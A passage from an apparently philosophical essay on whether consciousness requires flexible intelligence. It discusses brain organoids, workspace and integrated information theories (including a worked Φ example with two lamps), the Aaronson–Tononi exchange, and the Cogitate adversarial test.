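Brain organoids, unlike a disconnected hemisphere, did not develop inside a person. They are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, usually from skin cells that scientists have turned back into stem cells. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, describe the usual method. The stem cells first form small balls, which scientists treat so that they start to become nerve tissue. On about the eleventh day, scientists embed the balls in a gel, and a few days later they move them to a rotating or shaking container. The cells organise themselves into structures like those of an embryo's brain, and after two months the organoid is typically 2–4 millimetres across. Its growth is limited because it has no blood vessels to feed its centre.

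*'Consciousnessoids'* (Lavazza, 2021) discusses a study in which brain organoids developed regular rhythms of electrical activity by the age of ten months without outside input. A computer program that the researchers had trained to estimate the age of premature babies from their EEGs could also estimate the age of the organoids from their activity. Lavazza takes this to mean that the program found no significant difference between the organoids and the babies. That seems too strong, because two things can change with age in similar ways and still be very different. For example, you can estimate the age of both a tree and a fish by counting rings, in the trunk and in the scales.

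Organoids can interact with the world outside them. Some grow simple eye-like structures and respond to light. In another experiment, nerve fibres from organoid tissue grew into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract, though the contraction served no purpose.

The most famous experiment used a flat layer of cultured neurons rather than an organoid. In 2022, Brett Kagan and his colleagues grew the neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game *Pong*. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons according to where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable pulse after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The rallies got longer with practice.

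Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, quotes the team's claim that the neurons showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". But the team used "sentient" to mean roughly that the neurons responded adaptively to sensory signals, which doesn't imply that they felt anything. The culture learned to vary its activity in a new situation, so it had a little of the flexibility that a counterexample would have to lack. This learning is poor evidence of experience, as is learning in the rat's severed spinal cord.

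### The dispute over conscious organoids

Jackson reports wide agreement that the chance of any awareness in the organoids made so far is "extremely low". The International Society for Stem Cell Research says there is no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in them, and exempts them from some kinds of ethical review. The German National Academy of Sciences doesn't expect organoids to be conscious in the foreseeable future. Sceptics point out that organoids lack many of the brain's main structures and have no body through which to perceive or act.

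Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think this confidence is premature. They note that the most advanced organoids have more neurons than a cockroach, and that scientists are finding ways to give them blood vessels and the cells they lack. Heart organoids start to beat on their own once they are mature enough, and brain organoids organise themselves and already form some of the networks that scientists associate with consciousness. Wood and colleagues' main argument is that sceptics should therefore explain why consciousness in particular would fail to appear as brain organoids mature.

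This is a fair challenge to anyone who says organoids could *never* be conscious, but a weaker reason to expect that they will be. Beating needs only heart cells that contract together, whereas consciousness may need parts that an organoid doesn't grow, such as a working brainstem. The isolated hemispheres add to this worry, because they fell into a state like deep sleep when cut off from the brainstem and thalamus, even though they contain far more tissue than any organoid and developed in a living child.

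Wood and colleagues also limit their argument to organoids with several brain regions, since tissue that models only one region may not be integrated enough. If an organoid became conscious by growing to resemble a whole brain, it might also gain the ability to learn and solve problems, in which case it would not be a counterexample to the capacity claim.

A much simpler organoid would be a better counterexample. Jackson considers the possibility that scientists could test painkillers on organoids by producing activity like that of a brain in pain. If such an organoid felt pain, it would be close to an ideal case. At present this is only conceivable, because nobody knows whether a circuit involved in pain in a whole brain would produce any feeling by itself.

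## Very simple systems that satisfy theories of consciousness

An organoid cannot tell researchers whether it is in pain, so they have to rely on a theory of what experience requires. Scientists developed most theories of consciousness to explain human experience, but much simpler systems than an organoid may also meet their conditions. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that, for most theories, one can design a network of about ten neurons that does everything the theory requires, though hardly anyone would call the network conscious. They called this the small network argument.

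A network of ten neurons can do very little, so if one of these theories is right, the capacity claim is probably false. But someone who is sure that the network isn't conscious can conclude instead that the theory is wrong.

### A workspace made of ten neurons

Global workspace theory is the most interesting functional theory to test this way because its supporters connect consciousness so closely with new and difficult tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reduce the theory to four conditions in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. They think that if the theory is true, a system has experiences if and only if it meets all four.

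1. The system has several processes, or modules, that work in parallel.
2. Their outputs compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace. The winner depends both on the strength of the outputs and on the current state of the workspace.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates what gets in, partly to keep it coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the result back to enough of the modules.

They then describe a five-neuron network that comes close to meeting these conditions. It has two sensory neurons, two neurons that form the workspace and one that moves a robot's limb. They think adding a few more neurons might be enough to meet the conditions completely.

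Suppose a tiny shellfish has ten neurons. Three are detectors, for shade, touch and heat. Three form the workspace, one for each detector, and each keeps itself active and suppresses the other two. The remaining four all receive the workspace's output. One closes the shell, one stops the animal feeding, one stays on for a few seconds as a simple memory, and one makes the touch detector more sensitive.

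When a fish swims overhead and brushes against the shell, the detectors for shade and touch both fire. The touch signal is stronger, so the touch neuron in the workspace suppresses the other neurons there and sends its signal to all four receivers. The shell closes, feeding stops, the memory neuron switches on, and for a few moments touch is more likely to win again.

The shellfish has parallel modules, competition between them and a broadcast. The third condition, that the workspace manipulates signals, is the most doubtful, because the shellfish's workspace does little more than hold one signal and suppress conflicting ones. A couple of extra neurons might be enough to meet this condition without making the animal any cleverer.

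The animal is nearly helpless. It does the same thing whether something shades it, touches it or heats it, and varies its response only as a thermostat does. Its connections never change, so it can't learn that the shadow of a certain rock is harmless.

Broadcasting lets people respond in new ways because it connects many processes that do different things. The shellfish has very few processes to connect, so if consciousness consists in broadcasting, the shellfish could be conscious without being flexible. Workspace theory can therefore explain why conscious *people* are flexible without implying that every conscious being is.

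### The trivial realisation argument

In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin uses cases like this to argue against the theories. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. According to some theory, having a certain mechanism is sufficient for a system to have conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system that has this mechanism.
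3. The simple system is not conscious.
4. So the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of them.

The opening premise applies to any theory that identifies consciousness with a particular process, such as broadcasting or having thoughts about one's own mental states, but not to theories on which consciousness has a biological basis that nobody understands yet. Someone who holds such a theory can consistently say that we don't know enough to judge unfamiliar cases.

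Shevlin argues that it should be possible to build a simple system that satisfies each theory, because the theories describe processes that could run in a system with little intelligence, no drives and few senses. None of the theorists gives us reason to think, for example, that a global workspace has to produce complex behaviour. Shevlin doesn't build a system for each theory, so he presents his argument as a conditional challenge, asking whether we should reject a theory if someone found a trivial version of its mechanism.

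The challenge also arises for real programs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a program from the 1990s that organised university seminars by sending and reading emails. Its designers were trying to implement a global workspace. CMattie is much more capable than the shellfish, but few people would worry about deleting it.

The argument then depends on our reason for believing the simple system is not conscious. Shevlin relies on the ordinary expectation that a conscious being has some general intelligence, which a simple robot lacks. But that expectation is very close to the capacity claim, so a defender of the claim can't use the argument as independent support for it.

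We have no evidence that ordinary gadgets have experiences, but this doesn't support the premise, because conscious gadgets couldn't tell us about their experiences. A critic might still object that if ten connected switches were enough for experience, countless gadgets would have it, but this objection relies on a judgment that the idea is very improbable to begin with. Most people share this judgment, and it deserves some weight, but it isn't an observation.

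### Accepting that the small system is conscious

A theorist can accept that the shellfish has experiences. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, mentions that the neuroscientist Victor Lamme takes this view of systems that meet his own theory's conditions. Albantakis, who helped develop integrated information theory, is sympathetic. She argues that any theory that gives principled conditions for consciousness must imply that some simplest system meets them, and that we should be prepared to call that system conscious.

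This seems right, but the simplest conscious system needn't be very simple. The simplest machine that can fly a passenger across the Atlantic still has many parts. If the correct theory has demanding conditions, the simplest conscious system could be as complicated as a bee and have a good deal of flexible capacity.

Shevlin sees two problems with accepting that very simple systems are conscious. The first is that many people will think a *conscious* robot has some moral status, whereas we can agree that a simple robot has attention or memory without changing how we treat it. This problem may be less serious than it seems, because a being whose experiences were neither good nor bad for it might have no moral claims. The second is that the result conflicts with what people already believe about which things are conscious, though a good theory may have to correct some of those beliefs.

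Workspace theory has a more specific difficulty. Albantakis points out that it has no principle for separating overlapping workspaces. If we ignore any one of the shellfish's four receivers, the other nine neurons still form a workspace that broadcasts to three receivers. If we ignore any two, the other eight form a workspace that broadcasts to two. So the animal contains ten smaller workspaces as well as the full one, and the theory gives us no way to tell whether it contains one conscious being or eleven. Nor does the theory make clear how a small workspace's experience would differ from a large one's. These problems suggest that workspace theory is an incomplete account of what experience is, though they don't show that the shellfish is unconscious.

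### Denying that it has the mechanism

Another reply is that the small system only appears to have the mechanism. Shevlin's example concerns higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought about it. A programmer connects a camera to a unit that models its surroundings, then adds a second unit that records the first unit's state. A higher-order theorist can answer that this machine doesn't satisfy the theory, because the records aren't thoughts and the camera's signals aren't sensations.

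That may well be correct, but we then need to know what makes something a thought. If the theorist gives an exact answer, the programmer may be able to meet that condition with another simple device. Shevlin adds that this reply is harder for workspace theorists to use. Philosophers can still argue about what the ordinary word "thought" means, but scientists introduced "global workspace" as a technical term and should be able to define it.

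Workspace theorists have not agreed on what a system needs to be conscious. Albantakis notes that when Dehaene and his colleagues built a simple computer model of a workspace in 1998, they warned that it was not an exhaustive description of a conscious one. But they didn't fully list what was missing. In 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues proposed four conditions. One is that attention must depend on the state of the workspace in a way that lets the system consult its modules one after another "to perform complex tasks".

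The shellfish doesn't meet Butlin and colleagues' conditions because it can't perform complex tasks. If those conditions are necessary for consciousness, every conscious being must be able to do something complex. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's version requires a similar kind of attention but doesn't mention complex tasks. The two groups are trying to state the same theory, yet they disagree about something close to the capacity claim. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from people, who meet both sets of conditions.

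Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer less demanding conditions partly because of thought experiments. Butlin and colleagues require the workspace to have a limited capacity. But if your working memory grew from about seven items to ten thousand, you presumably wouldn't become unconscious, so limited capacity can't be necessary.

We can also go in the other direction and suppose that your working memory shrank from seven items to six, then five, and eventually one, while your brain lost its specialised processes one at a time. It is hard to believe that losing any single item or process would end your experience, but losing them all might, just as plucking all of a man's hairs makes him bald even though plucking one never does. So we can't learn much about a system with ten neurons from our intuitions about small changes to a human being.

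### Limiting the theory to human beings

A theorist can also agree that the shellfish isn't conscious and say that the theory was only meant to apply to people. Albantakis uses Jonathan Birch's terms for the two options. On a "cautious" interpretation, workspace theory is only the claim that a broadcasting network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults. On an "ambitious" interpretation, competition for a workspace and broadcasting from it are evidence of consciousness in any system.

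The cautious interpretation avoids the trivial realisation argument, but it leaves part of consciousness unexplained, even in people. Shevlin points out that if broadcasting gives rise to experience in a person but not in a simple robot, the person must have something besides broadcasting that the robot lacks.

This reply also removes the best theoretical support for the capacity claim, because a defender needs workspace theory to extend the results of human experiments to all kinds of beings. On the cautious interpretation, the theory doesn't apply to newborns, jellyfish or shellfish, so a defender can't use it to show that any of them is unconscious. The ambitious interpretation applies to them all but may count the shellfish as conscious. The defender therefore needs a version of the theory that applies to all kinds of beings and is also hard to satisfy.

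### Adding a further condition

The obvious way to get a version of workspace theory that small networks don't satisfy is to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that people who find the small network argument persuasive suspect that consciousness has a further necessary condition, X, which small networks don't meet. They add that the argument isn't a special problem for workspace theory, because it affects most functional theories. Scientists prefer simple theories, and a simple theory is likely to describe something that a simple system can do. The main exceptions are theories that describe the human brain in so much detail that only a human brain could satisfy them, and these would also exclude every other animal.

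Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that any proposed X should be intuitively plausible and that the science of consciousness should give us some reason to accept it. Albantakis is stricter and considers it unscientific to add a minimum size, a minimum complexity or a requirement that the system be alive if the addition explains nothing and only serves to avoid an unwelcome result. But a requirement that excludes small systems can be justified. For example, if someone had independent evidence that experience depends on metabolism, it would be reasonable to require metabolism.

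Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss several candidates, including the capacity to represent things, to think, to act as an agent and to have a point of view. They say it isn't clear that a tiny network could think, be an agent or have a point of view in the relevant sense, so these conditions might exclude it. (They are mainly interested in language agents, which are programs that use a language model to form plans and carry them out, and they argue that no plausible X would exclude those.)

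A point of view may be easier to have than they suggest. On one account they discuss, having one means distinguishing changes you cause from changes that come from outside. When the shellfish closes its shell, the two halves press together and set off the touch detector, so the animal can't tell its own touch from a fish's. An eleventh neuron could fix this by suppressing the detector whenever the shell closes, but the animal would be no more capable of complex, varied or new tasks.

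Thinking and agency look more demanding, but how demanding depends on what we mean by them. If an agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal, a simple animal could be one. If an agent has to weigh alternatives and adapt its plans, the condition excludes the shellfish, but then it is more or less the capacity claim itself. Adding it to the theory would make the capacity claim true on that theory without giving us any new reason to believe it. The defender would need evidence that people need this kind of agency to have experiences, not only to use them.

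### What integrated information theory claims

If the shellfish is conscious according to functional theories, that is because of what its neurons do. Integrated information theory (IIT) is a structural theory, so it does not require the neurons to do anything useful. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed IIT by starting with experience and asking what kind of physical system could account for it.

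Tononi and Koch think every experience has five features. It exists for the one who has it. It has parts, such as a colour and a shape. It is specific, because it differs from every other experience one could be having. It is unified, so seeing the word "honeymoon" isn't the same as seeing "honey" and "moon" separately. And it is definite, because it includes some things and leaves others out.

The theory matches each feature with a requirement for physical systems. The system must affect itself, and its parts must affect one another in a specific way. Any division of the system into separate parts must remove some of these effects. If several overlapping systems meet these requirements, only the one that loses the most of them when divided is conscious. Workspace theory has no rule for overlapping systems.

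According to IIT, an experience *is* the complete pattern of causes and effects within such a system. Φ, or "phi", measures how much of that pattern depends on the system being a whole. A bag of marbles has a Φ of zero because the marbles don't interact, so Mallatt agrees with IIT's supporters that the theory doesn't imply that everything is conscious.

The theory also implies that a brain could be conscious while almost none of its neurons were firing. Tononi and Koch suggest that some meditators may approach this state when they are aware but have no particular thoughts or sensations. According to the theory, a neuron that isn't firing but could fire still affects what the system is likely to do next, so it contributes to the experience. If a drug prevented that neuron from firing, it would contribute nothing, even though it would be just as silent.

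### Two lamps and a cut

A small example shows how Φ works. Two lamps, A and B, are connected so that every second each takes the state the other just had. If A is on and B is off now, then in one second A will be off and B will be on, with probability 1.

Now cut the connection from A to B, and let B's next state depend on the toss of a coin. Lamp A will still go off, but B now has only a 50% chance of coming on. The probability of the state that would have followed has fallen from 1 to ½. One can measure what the cut has destroyed by

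loss = log₂(probability before the cut / probability after the cut) = log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting the connection from B to A also costs 1 bit. So there is no way to separate the lamps without losing something.

In a one-way chain, B copies A, but A doesn't respond to B. Suppose a switch outside the pair keeps A on, and B is off. A second from now, both will be on. As before, cutting the connection from A to B loses 1 bit of information. There is no connection from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing.

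| Direction of the cut | Lamps that copy each other | One-way chain |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 bit lost | 1 bit lost |
| From B to A | 1 bit lost | 0 bits lost |
| Smallest loss | 1 bit | 0 bits |

IIT uses the smallest loss because every part of a unified system has to affect the rest *and* be affected by it. The two lamps that copy each other meet this requirement, but the chain doesn't. Even a chain of a million lamps has a Φ of zero, because the later lamps have no effect on the earlier ones.

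This example simplifies the real calculation. In the full version, researchers must also work out how much the present state reveals about the past, examine every group of units as well as each single unit, and compare entire patterns of cause and effect, not just the probability of one outcome. They must then repeat all this for every overlapping system to find the one with the highest Φ. The number of one-way cuts alone rises from two for two units to 1,022 for ten and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Researchers can therefore calculate Φ exactly only for very small networks, and nobody has done it for a brain.

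The two lamps can do nothing but change places forever, which isn't complex, varied or new. If IIT is right and the lamps aren't part of a larger system with a higher Φ, they have a minimal experience. That would disprove even the weaker claim that consciousness occurs only in kinds of things that are flexible when healthy, since no pair of lamps like this was ever flexible.

### Reasons to take the theory seriously

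There are reasons to take IIT seriously despite its strange consequences. Its supporters think it explains why some parts of the brain matter much more to consciousness than others. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report being less conscious. According to Albantakis, the cerebellum is divided into modules and its signals travel mainly in one direction, so it resembles a collection of one-way chains. IIT also inspired the perturbational complexity index, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious people fairly well.

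This evidence supports IIT less than it appears to. Mallatt notes that any theory that makes consciousness depend on signals passing back and forth can explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to it. The index also doesn't calculate Φ. Someone could accept that a complex response shows a human brain is conscious and still deny that two lamps are conscious.

IIT offers another explanation of why known conscious beings tend to be flexible. Albantakis describes computer simulations in which simple creatures with artificial neural networks evolved over many generations. Their integrated information increased when their surroundings were complex enough and their networks were subject to biological limits, such as a limit on size. The likely reason, according to Mallatt, is that a network with feedback can do more than a one-way network with the same number of neurons.

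If IIT is correct, natural selection favoured integrated brains because they were efficient, and consciousness came with the integration. Intelligence and consciousness would then go together in evolved animals, but not in all systems. A pair of lamps could be conscious despite being able to do almost nothing. A conventional computer that simulated a person's brain could solve any problem that person could, yet experience next to nothing. This explanation rivals the one in the second step of the argument for the capacity claim.

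### Aaronson's objection

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that IIT would make some simple things far *more* conscious than people are. He says he could live with the idea that simple things are slightly conscious, as IIT implies a pair of lamps would be.

One of his examples is a system that does a single piece of arithmetic over and over. Given three numbers a, b and c, it calculates

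a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c.

Changing any one of the three numbers changes all three results, so the system mixes its information very thoroughly. DVD players use the same kind of arithmetic to correct errors caused by scratches. Now let the system hold n numbers, each with p possible values. All n together can carry n log₂ p bits of information, and Aaronson shows that a version of the system has

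Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of that total. If n is large enough, say 10¹⁴, Φ exceeds any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet the system isn't intelligent at all.

Aaronson argues that Φ would also be high in some networks where each component is connected to only a few others, as in a physical machine. Supporters might otherwise object that such limited connections would make the real Φ much lower. His example is a large expander, a network in which each logic gate might have only three connections, but they are arranged so that any group of gates leads to a larger group, and information from one place soon spreads everywhere. The gates can be very simple, such as XOR gates, which switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on.

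Aaronson used an older definition of Φ, which adds the effects in the two directions instead of taking the smaller loss. On that definition, even the one-way chain of two lamps scores 1 bit. But the objection doesn't depend on the older definition, because one can feed the results back as the next inputs. Every part of the system then affects the rest and is affected by it.

### Tononi's reply

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the result in a 14-page response. Tononi said that a large expander network of XOR gates would be conscious, and that even a simpler arrangement, a flat square grid of the gates, would be conscious too. The Φ of such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a grid of a million gates would have a Φ of about a thousand. The Φ of a single line of gates stays tiny however long the line is.

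Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide to which systems are conscious, since people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases to know what we are talking about. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. Physicists could redefine heat as the motion of molecules only because boiling water was still hotter than ice under the new definition. He thinks a theory of consciousness likewise has to imply that people are conscious and that a grid of logic gates isn't.

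Aaronson is right that we need clear cases, but it is doubtful that the grid is one. We can feel that boiling water is hot, but nobody has observed whether a grid has experiences. Our confidence that it has none seems to come mainly from its doing nothing intelligent. Aaronson himself says that the arithmetical system does nothing we would want to call intelligent, "let alone conscious". Anyone who uses the grid to refute IIT, and then uses IIT's failure to support the capacity claim, has probably assumed the capacity claim from the start.

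Tononi also thought that evidence from neuroscience, such as the cerebellum and dreamless sleep, should count for more than intuition. Aaronson found this ironic, and asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. Removing it has little effect on what the patient reports, but perhaps it had experiences of its own that the patient never knew about. Tononi supports IIT with the common belief that it had none, so his critics may argue against IIT with the equally common belief that grids have no experiences. This seems to be Aaronson's best point. A supporter could respond by claiming only that IIT explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to the *patient's* experience.

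Tononi's most unusual argument was about looking at a blank wall. The experience has a lot of structure, even though it seems empty, because every point on the wall is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near them or far from them. Tononi thinks something in the brain must have causes and effects with the same structure, and a grid of connected units does. Aaronson objected that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall doesn't. This is slightly unfair, since Tononi's argument concerns the grid in the observer's brain and not the wall. But even if a grid in the brain explains why space looks as it does to a person, it doesn't follow that the same grid would experience space on its own.

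It is also unclear what it would mean for a grid to be *more* conscious than a person, a question raised in one of the responses Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*. A person can be more awake than she was an hour ago, or notice more of what is around her, but neither comparison obviously applies to a grid. Until supporters explain what the "amount" of consciousness is, it is hard to know how absurd Aaronson's result is.

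Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, observes that critics treat the result as a refutation, while supporters can treat it as a discovery. Which reaction is more reasonable depends on the strength of the other evidence for IIT. The claim that moving clocks run slower also sounds absurd, but physicists accept it because they have measured the effect. Tononi has no comparable measurement, so he must rely on the five features of experience and the reasoning from them to Φ.

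That reasoning has gaps. Aaronson found no derivation of Φ in the papers he read, and asked why its definition kept changing if the five features determined it. Tononi and Koch admit that nobody has proved there is only one way to translate the features into physical requirements. Mallatt, who admires much of the theory, worries that its developers took many steps of reasoning without checking each against evidence, so one early mistake could make everything after it wrong. Someone could therefore agree that experience is unified and still doubt that every unified system has experiences.

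### The dispute over whether the theory is scientific

In 2023, the disagreement became a public dispute about whether IIT is science. Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory had agreed to jointly test some of their conflicting predictions in experiments on people. The first results agreed with some predictions of each theory and counted against others. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) recounts that the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming was concerned about how the science media had presented them. That September, Fleming and more than a hundred other researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience.

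The letter's main complaint was that the experiments hadn't tested the theory's central claims. They had tested predictions about where and when the human brain is active during an experience, which could be true even if consciousness isn't integrated information. The signatories also objected that journalists were describing IIT as a leading theory although it implied that inactive grids of logic gates could be conscious. They worried that a theory with such implications could influence decisions about coma patients, fetuses and organoids.

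Many researchers who don't accept IIT thought the letter went too far. David Chalmers agreed that the theory had many problems but considered the label disproportionate and damaging to the whole field. Closer To Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* compares IIT to the multiverse, which cosmologists still discuss despite similar complaints about testing, though it adds that the multiverse has more independent support.

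In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, Michał Klincewicz and other critics again argued that the core of IIT is unscientific because no experiment could test it. Tononi and his colleagues defended the theory again in the same journal, replying that the critics were judging it by the standards of a rival approach, which studies the functions of consciousness and leaves out experience itself. The reply continues an argument from *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, where Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) wrote that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools for studying consciousness, but that it is a fallacy to assume that science can only explain objective properties.

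"Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for IIT. People usually reserve the word for practices like astrology, whose supporters ignore or explain away failed predictions. IIT's developers state their claims precisely enough for Aaronson to derive consequences from them, and they have made predictions that could fail. For instance, Albantakis describes a prediction that changing the connections between certain neurons would change a person's experience even if the neurons' activity stayed the same.

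Albantakis reports that other researchers distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for measurable signs of integrated information that go with consciousness, from "strong" IIT, the claim that the two are identical in every system. Experiments on people can support the weak version, but the lamps and the grid are conscious only if the strong version is true.

Albantakis replies that simple models connect the two versions. Researchers can calculate exactly how the causal structure of a small network changes when they alter it, use the result to predict what should happen in a similar part of the brain, and ask people what they experience. If many surprising predictions of this kind turned out to be correct, the strong version would become more credible, as physicists trust the theory of gravity for distant stars because it works so well nearby. (Some critics argue that no behavioural evidence could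 ever favour a theory based on causal structure, which is a separate objection.)

But successful predictions about people would not by themselves show that integration is enough for experience. Everyone in the experiments also has a living brain, a workspace (if workspace theorists are right) and many flexible abilities, and any of these might also be necessary. Physicists can check their calculations about distant stars against the light that reaches us, but a grid of logic gates gives no report that could be used to check whether it is conscious.

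## How likely such a discovery is, and how it could be confirmed

The argument for the capacity claim depends on the assumption that later science usually refines well-supported links and rarely overturns them. Scientists have already revised their criteria for consciousness several times, so we can check the assumption against those revisions.

### Criteria that people later revised

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes described how to tell a human being from a machine built to look like one. He thought a machine might utter words, for example by crying out when someone touched it, but could never reply sensibly to everything people said to it. He thought it might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because each of its actions would need its own mechanism, whereas reason works in every situation.

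Descartes's second test is very close to a test for flexible capacity. He applied both tests to animals and concluded that they have no reason and act mechanically. Scholars disagree about whether he also thought animals feel nothing, but some of his followers thought so. Hardly any scientist would now cite a dog's inability to hold a conversation as a reason to deny that it feels pain. So scientists no longer use the language test, and their demand for general reason is much weaker than it was.

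A dispute about frogs had the opposite outcome. In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of decapitated frogs. A frog would wipe the acid away with the nearest foot. If Pflüger had amputated that foot, the frog would try for a while with the stump and then often use the other foot. He concluded that the spinal cord must be conscious because it adapted its response to the circumstances.

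The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the frog had learned these movements while it still had a brain, and that the spinal cord was now carrying them out mechanically. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz slowly heated the water around frogs with and without brains, and only those with brains tried to escape. Most physiologists came to regard the wiping as a complicated reflex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) states the general lesson that we can't tell from flexible behaviour alone what produces it, because very different systems can behave alike.

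Pflüger and Lotze both treated flexibility as the mark of consciousness, but disagreed about whether the frog was really flexible. Neither considered that a spinal cord might feel the acid but be unable to vary its response. Goltz showed that the cord was less adaptable than Pflüger had thought, but nobody tested whether it felt anything, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

More recent revisions, like the one about dogs, have mostly recognized consciousness where it had been denied. Doctors accepted that newborns feel pain, and that some patients who never respond at the bedside are aware. These revisions give us some reason to expect that the present criteria are also too strict. But dogs, newborns and the patients who imagined playing tennis all have at least a little flexible capacity, so none of them is a clear exception to the capacity claim.

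That isn't surprising, because people often came to recognise that these beings were conscious by finding abilities they had overlooked, and this method can't reveal a conscious being without such abilities. The record is therefore weak evidence that no conscious beings without them exist, though it is better evidence that science will have trouble recognising them.

### Unconceived alternatives

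In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a more general reason to distrust present theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives they have thought of. This works only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argues that they often haven't.

One of Stanford's examples is heredity. Darwin thought that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and produced similar parts in the child. He seems never to have considered that the child's features might develop from the same inherited material as the parent's, rather than being produced by the parent's body. That idea would have explained much of his evidence equally well, and later biologists accepted something like it. Stanford finds enough cases like this to conclude that scientists today are probably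 also missing good alternatives.

The second step of the argument for the capacity claim is open to this objection because it is an inference to the *best explanation* of the link between consciousness and flexible control, namely that consciousness performs the control or requires it. There is already at least one rival explanation, which is that evolution favoured integrated brains because they were efficient and consciousness came with the integration. If Stanford is right, there may be others that nobody has thought of.

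Philosophers who are more optimistic about science reply that the well-tested parts of a mature theory usually survive, even when scientists replace the rest. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light glass reflects. He thought light was a vibration in a substance called the ether. Physicists have abandoned the ether but still use his equations. Optimists add that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's time, with better methods, so they are less likely to miss a good alternative theory.

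This is a reasonable reply for optics, but the science of consciousness is much less mature. *Consciousness science* (2025), a review of the field, cites a count of more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. It also cites an analysis of experiments on the leading theories, in which only 15% challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one. Some findings do look secure. In mammals, for example, the cortex and thalamus are strongly involved in consciousness and the cerebellum isn't. But researchers have also given up popular ideas, such as the proposal that consciousness is uniquely tied to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second.

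Even a link that survives may hold only within the range where scientists tested it, as Shevlin warned. So scientists could later discover that a worm has experiences without overturning anything psychologists have found about conscious processing in adults.

Stanford's argument doesn't favour the opponents of the capacity claim either. If scientists haven't yet thought of the true theory, they can't infer from present structural theories that simple systems are conscious. We should reserve some confidence for theories that nobody has proposed yet.

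### The Cogitate test

A defender of the capacity claim could answer much of this if one theory clearly beat its rivals, especially if that theory were global workspace theory. A group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium made the most thorough attempt so far to compare it with IIT, in the joint test behind the dispute over pseudoscience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted and what would count as a failure, and researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

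The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for between half a second and one and a half seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, but the researchers were mainly interested in the other pictures, which participants saw clearly but did not have to respond to. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 participants, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients.

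The theories disagree about where in the brain conscious experience occurs. Workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, at the front, while supporters of IIT emphasise areas at the back. The researchers tested three kinds of prediction.

1. Workspace theory implies that the prefrontal cortex should carry information about what a person is seeing. In the electrode recordings, a computer could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity, and with over 95% from activity at the back. But it could work out which way a face was turned only from the back. This is awkward for workspace theory, because people see which way a face is turned.
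2. IIT implies that activity at the back should last as long as the experience. Some of it did, at 25 of 657 electrodes, though information about which way a face was turned faded too early. Workspace theory implies a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. Many prefrontal electrodes showed the first burst, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts.
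3. IIT implies that areas at the back should stay synchronised throughout the experience, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theory implies a short-lived link between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas. The measure chosen in advance didn't show this link in the predicted form, though another measure did.

Both theories therefore did badly on something their supporters had agreed was important. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that the missing second burst is hard to blame on poor equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared.

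But we can't learn much about simple systems from the test. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they tested what each theory proposes about the brain, not its core claim. This was also the main complaint in the open letter against IIT. A workspace theorist can place the workspace somewhere else and still claim that consciousness is broadcasting. Other theories also make some of the same predictions, so a success for one theory would have partly supported those theories too.

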